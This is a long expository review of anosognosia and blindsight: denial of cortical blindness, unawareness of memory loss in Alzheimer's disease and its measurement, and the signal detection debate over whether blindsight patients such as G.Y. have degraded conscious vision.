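During the second episode he knew the time and place, but he said he could see while failing to name the objects in front of him. He blamed his difficulty in walking on bodily weakness. His earlier experience of blindness evidently did not help him recognise it at first. A supporter of the monitor theory can say that the second stroke affected a monitor that the first had spared. But the denial soon ended, so the stroke can't have destroyed a monitor that he needed to recognise his blindness. The monitor may have stopped working only temporarily, or he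 may have worked out by other means that he couldn't see.

Anton suggested that the damaged visual areas are disconnected from the speech areas, which then produce an invented response. This might explain the false descriptions, but Michel and colleagues object that it doesn't explain behaviour that involves no speech. A patient whose only problem was a cut link to language should still be able to show by gestures or movements that they can't see. Other researchers propose larger disconnections, between visual areas and those for attention or memory. These avoid the objection but are harder to test in patients who have only had a CT scan.

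Heilman also considered another fault, in which the monitor receives false signals through the older midbrain pathway that can survive the loss of V1. Carota, Bianchini and colleagues (2013), in *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"*, found some evidence for this in a 69-year-old man who was blind in the upper half of his visual field and strongly denied it. He couldn't respond deliberately to anything shown there, but he responded faster to something in the lower half if the same thing had just appeared in the blind half, so some information was getting through. However, people with blindsight, such as D.B., also receive such information and report seeing nothing. Carota and colleagues suggest that denial may require damage to the right hemisphere as well, though one patient can't establish that.

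Goldenberg and colleagues proposed in *Imagery without perception* (1995) that patients who deny their blindness mistake mental images for sight. They studied a woman who was completely blind after strokes on both sides of the brain and denied it. Many of the things she claimed to see came from what she had just heard or touched, which she apparently turned into mental images. She could also answer questions about the shapes of letters and the colours of objects, so her visual imagination still worked. An MRI scan showed that only small remnants of her V1 survived, on the left. Michel and colleagues recount that when the examiner held up a comb, the patient described a small exercise book. Asked whether the image might come from memory, the patient answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book".

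Goldenberg and colleagues thought the surviving islands of visual cortex might be necessary for such images. *Cortical blindness and visual imagery* (1995), a study of three cortically blind patients, concluded that people can picture things from memory without V1. On either view, a blind person can have the images the theory requires. The link to sounds and touch also makes the theory testable, since a patient's descriptions should change when the examiner changes what the patient hears or feels.

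However, many patients with Anton syndrome don't describe seeing anything that isn't there. Levine asked one patient how many fingers he was holding up, and the man said he couldn't attempt to tell. When Levine reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he raised his voice and said, "I can see well!!!" Mistaking mental images for sight doesn't explain his claim, because he had no image of the fingers to report. Patients who recover awareness also don't typically describe realising that what they saw was imaginary.

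### Blindness that starts in the eyes

People who go blind because of damage to their eyes usually know it. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, for example, have impaired sight and elaborate visual hallucinations, such as of unfamiliar people or buildings, but know that their sight is damaged. So vivid images alone don't produce denial. The patient must also fail at reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish images that come from the brain from those that come from the eyes.

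These patients have a working visual cortex, which may be able to register that input has stopped. They are also less likely to have the other brain damage that often accompanies cortical blindness, so they may be better at working out what has happened. The few exceptions point towards the second explanation. Michel and colleagues note that when Anton syndrome follows damage to the visual pathway before it reaches the cortex, as with a tumour pressing on the optic tract, patients tend to have frontal-lobe damage too. Rodríguez, Azariah and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized anosognosia, anosodiaphoria, and visual hallucinations with bilateral enucleation*, describe similarities with Anton syndrome in a patient who had lost both eyes and had severe injuries to both frontal lobes. An intact visual cortex is evidently not enough for awareness in such patients. However, frontal injuries can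 cause unawareness of many kinds of deficit, so these cases are weak evidence about patients with occipital strokes and no frontal damage.

Eye disease that progresses slowly can also go unnoticed in people without brain damage. In a study of 153 people with age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina, 56% were unaware of blind areas in their vision with both eyes open. Some of these areas were 30 degrees across, roughly the size of a hand at arm's length. About half of people with open-angle glaucoma don't know they have it, though many of them may not have lost much sight yet. Michel and colleagues suggest that in these diseases the brain's expectations of normal sight change as slowly as the sight itself, so the two never differ enough to produce an error.

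They use a different failure of expectation to explain why some people with cortical blindness deny it. To judge whether their sight has changed, people may try to imagine what it used to be like, using some of the same visual areas that the stroke destroyed. The imagined sight then matches their current experience, so they conclude that nothing is wrong. The authors summarize this as "no news is good news". Knowing facts about normal sight may not be enough to prevent this mistake. The man who had lost his colour vision said he had no trouble eating grey food, because "You just know what color your food is", and gave spinach as an example.

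This account implies, surprisingly, that a patient should be more likely to notice a partial loss than a complete one, because some working visual cortex is needed to produce an expectation and register a mismatch. In several cases, including Ferreira's, patients acknowledged their poor sight as some of it came back. Maddula's patient may be another example. When she asked for candles, her doctors suspected that she had regained some perception of light. If so, she had gone from having no signal to having one from which she could tell that the room was dark.

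But patients often recover from confusion in the same weeks, so their reasoning may have improved along with their sight. Yew's patient is harder to reconcile with the prediction. He denied his blindness when he could detect a moving hand, but had not denied it five years earlier, when he could only tell light from dark. He then stopped denying it without any measured improvement in his sight. Bedside measures of sight are too crude to rule out a small recovery, but his case fits better with a temporary problem in how he interpreted his failures.

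## Failing to record one's own failures: denied memory loss

People with Alzheimer's disease often say their memory is fine. The disease damages the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, so they may forget a conversation within the hour and later not remember having forgotten it. Denial of paralysis or blindness after a stroke usually fades within weeks, but unawareness in Alzheimer's disease tends to worsen as the disease advances.

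### One forgotten appointment

The most influential explanation is the Cognitive Awareness Model, which Agnew and Morris proposed in 1998 and Morris and Mograbi later revised. It extends Schacter's DICE model by adding a store of knowledge about oneself. Suppose a retired teacher misses a dentist's appointment and the receptionist phones to ask where she is. If her brain is healthy, the model describes roughly these steps:

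1. The phone call supplies evidence of a failure, which she takes in and holds in memory.
2. A comparator sets this evidence against her personal database, which contains "I keep my appointments". The comparator belongs to the executive system, the processes that direct attention and control behaviour.
3. The comparator detects a mismatch and sends a signal to the metacognitive awareness system, and she consciously realises that she forgot.
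4. She updates the database. One lapse may not change much, but after several she knows that she forgets appointments and starts writing them down.

Damage to different parts would lead to different reactions to the same phone call:

| Damaged part | What happens after the phone call | Form of anosognosia |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming evidence | She doesn't take in that she has missed anything | Primary |
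| Comparator | She hears that she missed the appointment but doesn't notice that this conflicts with what she believes about herself | Executive |
| Awareness system | Her brain detects the mismatch, but she never becomes conscious of it | Primary |
| Updating | She is embarrassed and apologises, and by evening she again believes that she keeps her appointments | Mnemonic |
| Personal database | She no longer has a clear idea of how reliable she used to be, so the lapse doesn't surprise her | No separate name |

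Researchers define primary anosognosia in different ways. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, attribute it to broken connections that keep information from reaching awareness or keep higher processes from influencing it. Andrade, Guieysse and colleagues (2023), in *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, place the fault in the awareness system itself.

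Researchers can separate the mnemonic form from the other two by asking people to predict their score on a memory test, estimate it just after finishing, and predict it again later. Someone with the mnemonic form should be accurate just after the test and overconfident again later. Someone with the executive or primary form should still be wrong just after the test, so ratings alone can't distinguish those two. In the primary form, though, the fault is in the awareness system and the brain still detects the error, so the person might show implicit awareness.

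### Knowing it now and not an hour later

Stewart, McGeown and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for memory impairment in Alzheimer's disease*, asked 23 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy older people to judge their memory for word pairs before a test, just after it and an hour later. The patients tended to overestimate their memory beforehand. They were more accurate just after the test, but an hour later they were as inaccurate as before it.

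The patients' comparators must have been working at least partly, because the patients could tell at the time that they had done badly. They later forgot this because of the same impairment that had made them do badly. A stroke could paralyse someone's arm but spare their memory, so that they remember the next day that they couldn't lift a cup. Someone with memory loss needs memory both to do the task and to remember failing it, which makes this the clearest case of one loss removing both an ability and the record of its absence.

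If people are unaware of their memory loss because they forget their failures, they should be unaware of their other problems too, since they would also forget burning dinner or getting lost. Stewart and colleagues found some support for this when they compared patients' ratings of their own abilities with their carers' ratings. The gaps were larger in patients with worse memory, both for memory and for other abilities. The other neuropsychological tests showed no such relationship.

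The patients may have become overconfident again because they had forgotten the test. They might instead have remembered a bad score and dismissed it as unrepresentative, like the paralysed patient who couldn't put on gloves "just now" but expected to manage at home. Asking patients an hour later how the test had gone would help distinguish these explanations.

An earlier study found a less clear pattern. In 2006 Ansell and Bucks asked 18 people with Alzheimer's disease to predict how many words they would recall from a list of ten, and repeated this with two more lists. The patients lowered their predictions over the three lists. After a short delay, their average prediction for a fourth list was somewhat higher. The rise from the third list was not significant (P = 0.10), and the difference from the first prediction was borderline (P = 0.05). The patients may have been returning to overconfidence,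 or they may have kept some of what they had learned.

Silva, Pinho and colleagues, in *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease is caused by a failure to transfer*, tried to settle this over a longer period. They randomly assigned 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease to one of three memory training programmes, each with eleven visits over six weeks:

- One group did memory exercises, and the experimenter told them how they had done on each.
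- Another wore a camera that took pictures of their day, which they later looked through with the experimenter.
- The third kept a diary and read it aloud at each visit.

The patients' judgements during the memory tests were accurate, but their initial predictions remained too high. Because the predictions shifted with the training, Silva and colleagues conclude that the patients had retained something about their performance but failed to build it into their beliefs about themselves. Decades of normal memory may have outweighed the new evidence. Failing to update these beliefs is different from losing the record altogether, although both leave a patient overconfident. The diary could not easily have made up for either fault, since a diary of what somebody did doesn't list what they forgot.

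Initial predictions are also hard to interpret. Nobody can know how hard an unfamiliar test will be, and in one study patients' first predictions did not differ from those of healthy people. Both groups may have guessed what an ordinary person would score. A patient who guesses this way has left their own memory loss out of the estimate, but has not gone as far as claiming to have a good memory.

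### The petrified self

In 2009 Mograbi, Brown and Morris introduced the metaphor of the "petrified self" for a self-image that stays at a person's earlier level of ability. The retired teacher would still think of herself as the organised person she was at fifty, because she remembers being that person and doesn't retain the recent lapses that contradict that image. Lenzoni and colleagues reviewed the next ten years of evidence. Although two of the three reviewers had proposed the metaphor, they also reported findings that don't fit it.

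The petrified self requires old knowledge about oneself to survive while new knowledge is not retained. Most studies in the review support this. People with Alzheimer's disease usually remember distant periods of their lives better than recent ones. They lose specific episodes early, but general facts about themselves can survive until the disease is more severe. They also tend to imagine their future using the same themes as their memories of the past, which may keep them from appreciating what the disease will do to them.

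A few studies found no difference between distant and recent memories. Lenzoni and colleagues suspect that the interview method hides the difference by spreading a small number of memories over many periods of life. Other research found that people with mild Alzheimer's disease could still tell a coherent story of their lives, and were more concerned than healthy people about whether they were still the same person. A completely frozen self-image would not cause such concern. Lenzoni and colleagues reply that the metaphor was never meant to describe a self that cannot change. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute. Its testable claim is the narrower one that patients don't retain evidence of new failures.

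Amnesia without dementia should be a purer test, because Alzheimer's disease eventually damages much more than memory. Lenzoni and colleagues cite K.C., a much-studied man with severe amnesia, as an example of similar difficulty in updating the self-image. They also cite research on developmental amnesia, caused by hippocampal damage early in life, as possible evidence to the contrary. If someone with a badly damaged hippocampus can slowly learn general facts, they might learn that they have a bad memory, even if they can't remember any occasion when it failed.

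Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* that a broken comparator would freeze the self-image as effectively as memory loss, because it would never detect anything to store in the database. They consider the relative importance of the two causes an open question. They also note that there is little support for extending the model beyond Alzheimer's disease. One recent argument for doing so relied on eight studies of Alzheimer's disease, one of frontotemporal dementia and one of brain injury.

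### Errors that never register

Some patients seem to have trouble with the comparison itself. Dodson and colleagues found that people with Alzheimer's disease could predict their overall score on a memory test fairly well but were poor at judging whether each individual answer was right. When patients studied the material more often, their memory scores matched those of healthy participants, but their confidence in individual answers remained inaccurate, so forgetting can't easily explain the problem.

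Andrade and colleagues argue that a general failure to detect errors is the main cause of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease. Their dual-path hypothesis distinguishes two ways in which this failure can come about:

- In the direct path, the disease damages the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex, which help to detect errors. Patients then deny their deficits.
- In the indirect path, the disease damages the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which give events emotional importance. Patients can identify their errors but don't care enough about them to change their behaviour, which produces anosodiaphoria.

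Patients with damage to both systems would be the least aware and could not learn from their mistakes at all. Bertrand, Fischer and Mograbi (2020), in *Response*, make a related suggestion about apathy, which often accompanies unawareness in Alzheimer's disease. They think a patient who feels little when something goes wrong may leave the failure out when judging their own abilities.

The main evidence for the direct path comes from electrical recordings of the brain. Andrade's group followed 51 people who complained about their memory but performed normally, and whose brains contained deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. While participants tried to recognise words they had seen before, the researchers measured two brain responses to their mistakes: the error-related negativity, which mainly reflects detecting an error, and the error positivity, which mainly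 reflects being aware of it. Over five years, 15 people developed Alzheimer's disease, and their error positivity weakened. It strengthened in the 36 who remained normal.

However, participants made their errors in a memory task. People can tell that they have wrongly called a word familiar only if they remember something about which words they saw, so fading memory could itself weaken the brain's response to the mistake. Andrade and colleagues cite evidence that memory loss doesn't fully explain poor error monitoring in Alzheimer's disease, but the recordings don't establish this. The hypothesis also has difficulty with Stewart's patients, because taking the test made their estimates more accurate, which is hard to explain if their error detection had failed.

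Another study found that patients who monitored their memory poorly also tended to monitor their movements poorly, as expected if a single system detects errors in general. But only poor memory monitoring was related to unawareness of memory loss. Andrade and colleagues reply that people in the early stages of the disease make few movement errors, so they have little to overlook.

Brain scans haven't settled whether people are unaware of their memory loss because they fail to monitor their memory or because they fail to store what the monitoring detects. Several studies relate unawareness to shrinkage or low activity in the cingulate cortex and other frontal areas, which fits a failure of monitoring. Others relate it to weak connections between frontal areas and the hippocampus, which fits a failure of storage. Tondelli and colleagues found a link between unawareness and the medial temporal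 lobe, which contains the hippocampus, but Fujimoto and colleagues did not. Senturk and colleagues found no relationship between unawareness and the thickness of the cortex.

Bueichekú, Diez and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain*, looked for an earlier stage of this unawareness in older people without dementia. They classed participants as unaware if they did badly on two memory tests but reported little decline in their memory since high school or college. The 25 unaware people who had protein scans had more amyloid and tau, the two main proteins of Alzheimer's disease, than 72 people who did badly on the tests and reported decline. The extra deposits were in the midline of the default mode network, a group of regions involved in thinking about oneself. In a separate sample, unaware people had unusually strong connections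 in parts of this network, whereas studies of patients with Alzheimer's disease mostly report weak ones. The connections may strengthen before they weaken, but the study compared people at a single point in time and can't show this.

### Two ratings, both of which can be wrong

Most of these studies need a number for unawareness, and they obtain it in different ways. One method compares an estimate with a test result:

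discrepancy = (estimated score − actual score) / maximum score × 100

A patient who expects to remember eight words out of ten but remembers two has a discrepancy of 60 percentage points. This measure compares the patient's prediction with an objective score, but the task is unfamiliar, and a patient may misjudge their performance on a word list and still know that they forget appointments.

The other common method is a patient–informant discrepancy, as in the VATA-m. Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues (2021), in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, used 13 questions about everyday memory, each with answers from 0 (never able to do it) to 4 (always able). They calculated the gap like this:

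discrepancy = (patient's rating − informant's rating) / average of the two ratings

If a patient rates her memory 3 and her husband rates it 1, the discrepancy is 2 / 2 = 1. But if he is exhausted and rates it 1 when it should be 2, an accurate rating would have given a discrepancy of only 0.4, even though her own answer was the same.

Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, warn that informants' anxiety, depression, personality or burden can distort their ratings. Lenzoni and colleagues note that unawareness is linked to greater burden on carers. A carer worn out by looking after someone who won't accept help may rate that person more harshly, which increases the measured unawareness. Still, in one study informants' ratings predicted patients' actual decline, even when the informants did not live with the patient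 or speak to them every day.

The two methods may not measure the same thing. Bastin and colleagues also gave participants 20 pairs of words to learn. When people couldn't recall the second word of a pair, they predicted whether they would recognise it among five choices. The participants had mild cognitive impairment, meaning measurable memory problems that still allowed them to live independently. Those who later developed Alzheimer's disease overestimated what they would recognise, and their predictions matched the results no better than chance, although their predictions about general knowledge questions were better than chance. Neither their accuracy on the word pairs nor their overconfidence was related to their questionnaire score.

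Poor memory may explain the difference between the two tasks. People who can't recall a word usually use whatever fragments come to mind to judge whether they would recognise it. These patients may have had too few fragments of the new word pairs to do this. In that case, memory loss can impair self-assessment even during a test, before the patient has had time to forget the result.

### How common unawareness is, and whether it predicts dementia

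Cacciamani and colleagues report that between 40% and 91% of people with Alzheimer's dementia are unaware of their deficits, while Bueichekú and colleagues give a range of 20% to 80%. The rate varies mainly with the severity of the dementia, but also with the method used to assess awareness. The three studies in Cacciamani's review that found rates of around 40% all used the same questionnaire for patients and informants. A study that used a semi-structured interview about the patient's thinking, daily activities, emotions and social life found a higher rate.

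For mild cognitive impairment, Cacciamani and colleagues combined 18 studies, most of which compared patients' ratings with informants'. They expressed differences between groups in standard deviations, which indicate how much people within a group typically vary:

| Comparison | Studies | Difference in awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cognitive impairment with memory loss, compared with healthy people | 10 | −0.56 |
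| Mild Alzheimer's disease, compared with healthy people | 6 | −1.39 |
| Mild Alzheimer's disease, compared with mild cognitive impairment with memory loss | 14 | −0.75 |
| Mild cognitive impairment without memory loss, compared with the same condition with memory loss | 3 | 0.09 (not significant) |

If awareness scores follow a bell curve, the average person with mild cognitive impairment and memory loss is less aware than about 71% of healthy people, and the average person with mild Alzheimer's disease is less aware than about 92%. Results in the first three comparisons varied widely between studies. An earlier meta-analysis by Piras and colleagues found no reliable difference between people with mild cognitive impairment and healthy people.

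The last row of the table fits poorly with the petrified self account. If lost memories were the main cause of unawareness, people with memory loss should be less aware of their problems than people whose difficulties lie elsewhere. No such difference was detected, but a modest one could have been missed with only three studies and just over 100 people in each group. The studies may also underrepresent unaware people, because doctors often require a memory complaint before diagnosing mild cognitive impairment with memory loss, which excludes people who think nothing is wrong.

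Mild cognitive impairment has many causes and doesn't always lead to dementia, which may explain why studies of awareness have had conflicting results. Bastin and colleagues followed 44 people with the condition for up to four years. The 23 who developed Alzheimer's disease had overestimated their everyday memory at the start, and 18 of them met the study's threshold for unawareness. The other 21 had agreed with their informants about as well as healthy people did. But the 23 also had worse memory at the start, so their unawareness could partly reflect how far the disease had advanced.

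Larger studies suggest that unawareness of memory loss helps somewhat in predicting dementia. According to Cacciamani and colleagues, one two-year study found that unaware people with mild cognitive impairment were three times as likely to develop dementia as aware people. Another, by Hanseeuw and colleagues, found that poor awareness predicted dementia even among people with equal memory scores and amounts of amyloid. A 28-month study by Cova and colleagues found no such relationship, but it measured awareness with a single question from a depression scale.

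Many people go through a period of heightened concern about their memory before they become unaware of its decline. In Hanseeuw's study, healthy people who later developed mild cognitive impairment complained more about their memory than their informants did, until about 1.6 years before the diagnosis. Unawareness appeared about 3.2 years before dementia. In a Colombian study, people with a mutation that causes early-onset Alzheimer's disease also rated their memory as worse than their informants did until about the age of 35. They rated it as better than their informants did from about 43, around six years before dementia typically begins in this group.

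In Hanseeuw's study, awareness fell because informants reported more and more problems while patients' ratings of themselves stayed the same. This pattern would appear if patients no longer updated their self-image after new failures. Growing burden on the informants could explain part of the rise in their ratings, but not why patients didn't report more problems as their memory got worse.

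## Ability that is not reported: blindsight

People with blindsight have a visual ability they don't claim, and their own test scores often surprise them. By contrast, people who deny that they are paralysed, blind or forgetful claim abilities they have lost. Forced-choice tests can measure the ability in blindsight, but it is much harder to establish that the people tested experienced nothing, because the main evidence is their own report.

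### Helen, D.B. and G.Y.

Helen, the monkey whose V1 Weiskrantz had removed, kept improving long after she first reached for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey recalls that she still seemed unsure of herself, and that when she was upset or frightened she stumbled as if in the dark again. He suspected that she still doubted she could see, though nobody could ask her.

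D.B. lost the left half of his visual field when surgeons removed a growth from the back of his brain. When Weiskrantz asked him to guess about lights and letters shown there, he protested. His success seemed unreasonable to him, and he didn't think his correct answers came from his own sight.

Much of the later evidence comes from one man, G.Y., who lost nearly all of V1 in the left half of his brain after a road accident at age eight. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reviews the experiments on him. In one, by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, a small black circle flashed three times during one of two 600-millisecond periods, and G.Y. had to choose which one. When he knew in advance where the circle would appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one place in his blind field and 97% at another, but he reported being aware of it on only 65% and 62%.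 In other experiments he could tell which way a stimulus was moving, with almost no errors under some conditions, and could distinguish emotional expressions on faces.

### Which routes survive the loss of V1

Signals from the eyes normally pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1. From there they spread along two streams. The ventral stream runs through the temporal lobe and is used to recognize objects, while the dorsal stream runs through the parietal lobe and helps guide movements. Losing V1 cuts off the main input to both streams.

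The older pathway still carries signals from the eyes to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, and from there through the thalamus to areas of cortex beyond V1. Some fibres also run directly from the thalamic relay to those areas, including an area that specialises in movement. This may be why people with blindsight tend to respond better to moving things than still ones and are poor at recognising objects.

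These routes may not have worked as well at first. Damage to V1 makes many of the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain degenerate, and scans suggest that G.Y.'s connections reorganised after his childhood accident. His abilities as an adult may partly reflect decades of adjustment. Critics have suggested that small surviving islands of V1 explain some results. G.Y. has such a remnant, but it serves the centre of his gaze, and experimenters can avoid that part of his visual field. Nobody has mapped D.B.'s damage carefully, because metal clips in his brain make scanning a problem.

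### Saying "no" and choosing correctly

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can detect a light and how willing they are to say they saw one. Suppose that on each trial the brain receives a randomly varying amount of evidence for a light. When there is no light, the evidence follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A light shifts the whole curve towards higher values by d′ ("d prime"), the person's sensitivity. The person says "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called their criterion.

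Researchers can calculate sensitivity from two proportions, even though they can't observe the evidence. The hit rate is the proportion of light trials on which the person says "seen", and the false alarm rate is the proportion of blank trials on which they say it.

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.93) is about 1.5. The function Φ does the reverse. The second formula gives the bias, c, which is 0 for someone who favors neither answer and positive for someone who is reluctant to say "yes".

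Take a person with a d′ of 1 whose criterion is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the noise. A light raises the average evidence to 1, so the evidence has to be another 1.5 standard deviations higher before the person reports it:

hits = 1 − Φ(2.5 − 1) = 1 − Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.07

false alarms = 1 − Φ(2.5) ≈ 0.006

The person says "seen" on about 7% of the trials that contain a light and almost never when there is none. If the same person instead has to choose which of two intervals contained the light, they don't need a criterion, because they can pick the interval with more evidence. The difference in evidence between the two intervals averages 1, and its standard deviation is √2 because both intervals contribute noise. The person chooses correctly with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76.

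Changing the criterion alone changes how blind this person appears to be:

| Criterion | Says "seen" with a light | Says "seen" without one | Correct yes-or-no answers, if half the trials are blank | Correct forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% | 53% | 76% |

With the highest criterion, the person's yes-or-no answers would be barely more accurate than chance, even though the signal is the same in every row. A low rate of reported seeing therefore doesn't prove that a person was unaware. The calculation doesn't prove that they were aware either, because it describes how a signal guides answers without specifying whether the person experiences it.

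The example, with a bias (c) of 2, is close to G.Y.'s case. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey estimated about the same bias for G.Y. when he had to answer yes or no, and a bias of about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals.

### Hidden experience or no experience

Phillips argues that people with blindsight consciously see things in their blind field, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. On his account, a single conscious signal guides their correct guesses, but they don't report it because they use a strict criterion for saying they saw something. Campion, Latto and Smith made a similar case in 1983. The usual view adds an unconscious signal, which Phillips thinks researchers should not assume if a weak conscious signal explains the same results.

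His account predicts that people will report more awareness if the question makes it easier to say "yes". Stoerig and Barth tested G.Y. with bright white spots. When they asked him to press a key if he saw something, he hardly responded to spots in his blind field. When they asked him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded to the same spots across large parts of that field. Weiskrantz had found a similar change in another patient, E.Y.

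In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but deny that this awareness explains what the patients can do. A person may know that something appeared, perhaps by noticing their own eyes move, without any experience of what it was. Such a vague impression can't tell them whether a line was horizontal or vertical. Michel and Lau add that D.B. sometimes performed better when Weiskrantz arranged the conditions so that D.B. acknowledged no experience at all.

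Michel and Lau's main evidence is a comparison of G.Y.'s two visual fields. Persaud and colleagues (2011) showed him weaker stimuli on his good side so that he could discriminate equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. If he detected the stimuli equally well on both sides and only his criterion for reporting awareness differed, that criterion would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations higher on the blind side. Michel and Lau doubt that he would keep such different criteria during a single experiment, and cite evidence that healthy people find it hard to apply different criteria to different places.

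Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind person can recognise a red traffic light by its position, and someone who can't recognise shapes can recognise it by its colour. Both answer correctly, but they see it differently. If G.Y.'s blind field gives him only odd impressions, he could reasonably be less willing to call them seeing.

Something similar happens in healthy people. Lau and Passingham showed them a diamond or a square, followed 33 or 104 milliseconds later by a second shape that interfered with it. People identified the first shape equally well at both delays, but reported seeing it less often at the shorter one. According to Jannati and Di Lollo, the two shapes fuse into one at that delay, so people can work out what the first shape was without seeing it as a separate object. This makes Phillips's explanation plausible, but doesn't establish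 what G.Y. experiences.

The disagreement is partly about what a criterion is. For Phillips, it affects only what a person says or does. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of brain activity below which a person has no experience. Nerve cells that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, yet people don't see faint elephants. They suggest that in blindsight the signal may be good enough to support a guess but still fall below this level. If so, a strict criterion would explain the lack of awareness, and finding one would not show that the person had been aware.

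Phillips anticipated this objection. He considers the extra criterion unnecessary, and thinks a change of wording is more likely to alter a person's willingness to answer than what they see. Michel and Lau cite independent evidence that criteria can change within perception. For example, altering V1 activity in mice made them more or less ready to respond without much effect on their sensitivity. This supports the existence of such changes, but the mice could not report whether their experience had changed. Measuring c in a patient can't settle the question, because both sides expect it to be high.

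### Still and moving targets

Azzopardi and Cowey ran a more demanding test in 1997. If the same signal guides both kinds of answer, a person should be equally sensitive in a yes-or-no test and a forced choice, once researchers correct for the advantage of comparing two intervals (the √2 in the earlier calculation). For stationary targets, G.Y. was more sensitive in the forced choice even after the correction, while people with normal sight showed no such difference. Yoshida and Isa later found the same difference as G.Y.'s in monkeys with damage to V1.

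A 1998 follow-up also used moving targets. Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, describe the still targets as black-and-white stripes at four levels of contrast, and the moving ones as bars or clusters of dots. G.Y. again did better in the forced choice with the stripes, but his sensitivity to the moving targets was the same in both tests. Caution alone is therefore enough to explain why he denied seeing movement that he could detect, as Phillips would expect.

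Phillips claims that forced choices reveal a signal that caution hides when people answer yes or no. Brogaard and Gatzia argue that criteria can't explain blindsight because forced-choice tests remove their influence, but Phillips's explanation relies on this feature. The difference that remains with still targets after the correction is a more serious problem for him.

Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested how one signal could produce it. The usual calculation assumes that the criterion stays in place, but G.Y.'s might move from trial to trial. Suppose it varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The yes-or-no test then underestimates sensitivity:

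measured d′ = true d′ / √(1 + 1²)

A true d′ of 1 would appear as about 0.71. The forced-choice test would still give 1, because comparing two intervals doesn't involve the criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey found patterns in the order of G.Y.'s answers that were consistent with this.

Michel and Lau ask why the criterion would be unstable only for still targets. They suggest that someone who experiences movement can use that experience to keep the criterion steady, while someone who experiences nothing has to keep inventing one. Phillips attributes the instability to a lack of similar remembered experiences for comparison. Michel and Lau concede that his explanation would fit the results if G.Y. had more experience with movement than with still things in his blind field. They say this is possible, but that no evidence supports it.

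The correction is also uncertain. Phillips points out that the √2 rule fails in some experiments on healthy people. Michel and Lau reply that many of these experiments may have estimated sensitivity badly, and that the rule held in G.Y.'s good field and for movement in his blind field. A general failure of the rule is therefore unlikely to explain the result with the stripes. But the human evidence for this exception comes from one man, and an unstable criterion fits both accounts of why he didn't report what he could detect.

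### Betting on one's own answers

Another approach is to have people bet on their answers instead of asking what they saw. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) had G.Y. say whether a target was present and then bet on being right. Someone who knows when they are right should bet high on correct answers and low on wrong ones. G.Y. answered correctly 70% of the time but bet this way only 48% of the time.

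Phillips objects that a person can bet low because they dislike losing money, even if they suspect they are right. The game's rules also made it sensible to bet high every time, whatever the person knew about a particular answer. Bad betting could therefore reflect a poor strategy.

The 2011 experiment with matched fields partly answers this. G.Y. was as willing to place high bets on the blind side as on the good one, so a special fear of losing there can't explain the difference. But his bets on the blind side were less closely related to whether he was right on each trial. He seemed to know how well he did in general, like people with Alzheimer's disease who can predict their total score but misjudge individual answers. He had taken part in such experiments for years and could have learned from his results that his guesses were usually good. His self-assessment would then rest mainly on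 past results rather than the current signal.

G.Y.'s bets are better evidence for a loss of self-monitoring than for a complete absence of experience. They still seemed somewhat related to his accuracy on the blind side, and a healthy person with a vivid but confusing experience might also bet badly. Michel and Lau think it significant that years of practice did not teach him to monitor these impressions better, since people can learn to use unfamiliar sensations from devices that replace one sense with another.

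Persaud and Cowey also showed G.Y. a striped square in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked him to name the part where it had not appeared. At high contrast he still chose its real position 62% of the time, compared with 64% when the task was to choose it. They concluded that he could not have been conscious of the square's position, or he would have used that information to avoid it. Phillips proposes that G.Y. answered as usual unless he saw the square, and only then switched his answer. If he rarely counted anything as seeing, he would rarely have switched.

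### Asking for any sensation

Overgaard and colleagues had their patient, G.R., rate awareness on a graded scale rather than answer yes or no, and the ratings rose with accuracy. This favours the view that G.R. had degraded conscious vision. Graded scales don't always give this result. Michel and Lau point out that a patient studied by Mazzi and colleagues reported awareness on more than half the trials but performed at chance in four of five tasks. Evidently, a patient can be aware of something without being aware of the feature being tested.

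Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, looked for signs of awareness that don't depend on what people report. They recorded pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements in eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. Participants had to press a key when a red target appeared and indicate which way it was turned. Four participants often reported some awareness in the blind field. Their eyes reacted to images there, though less strongly than to images in the sighted field. As a group, the four who rarely reported awareness showed no such reaction.

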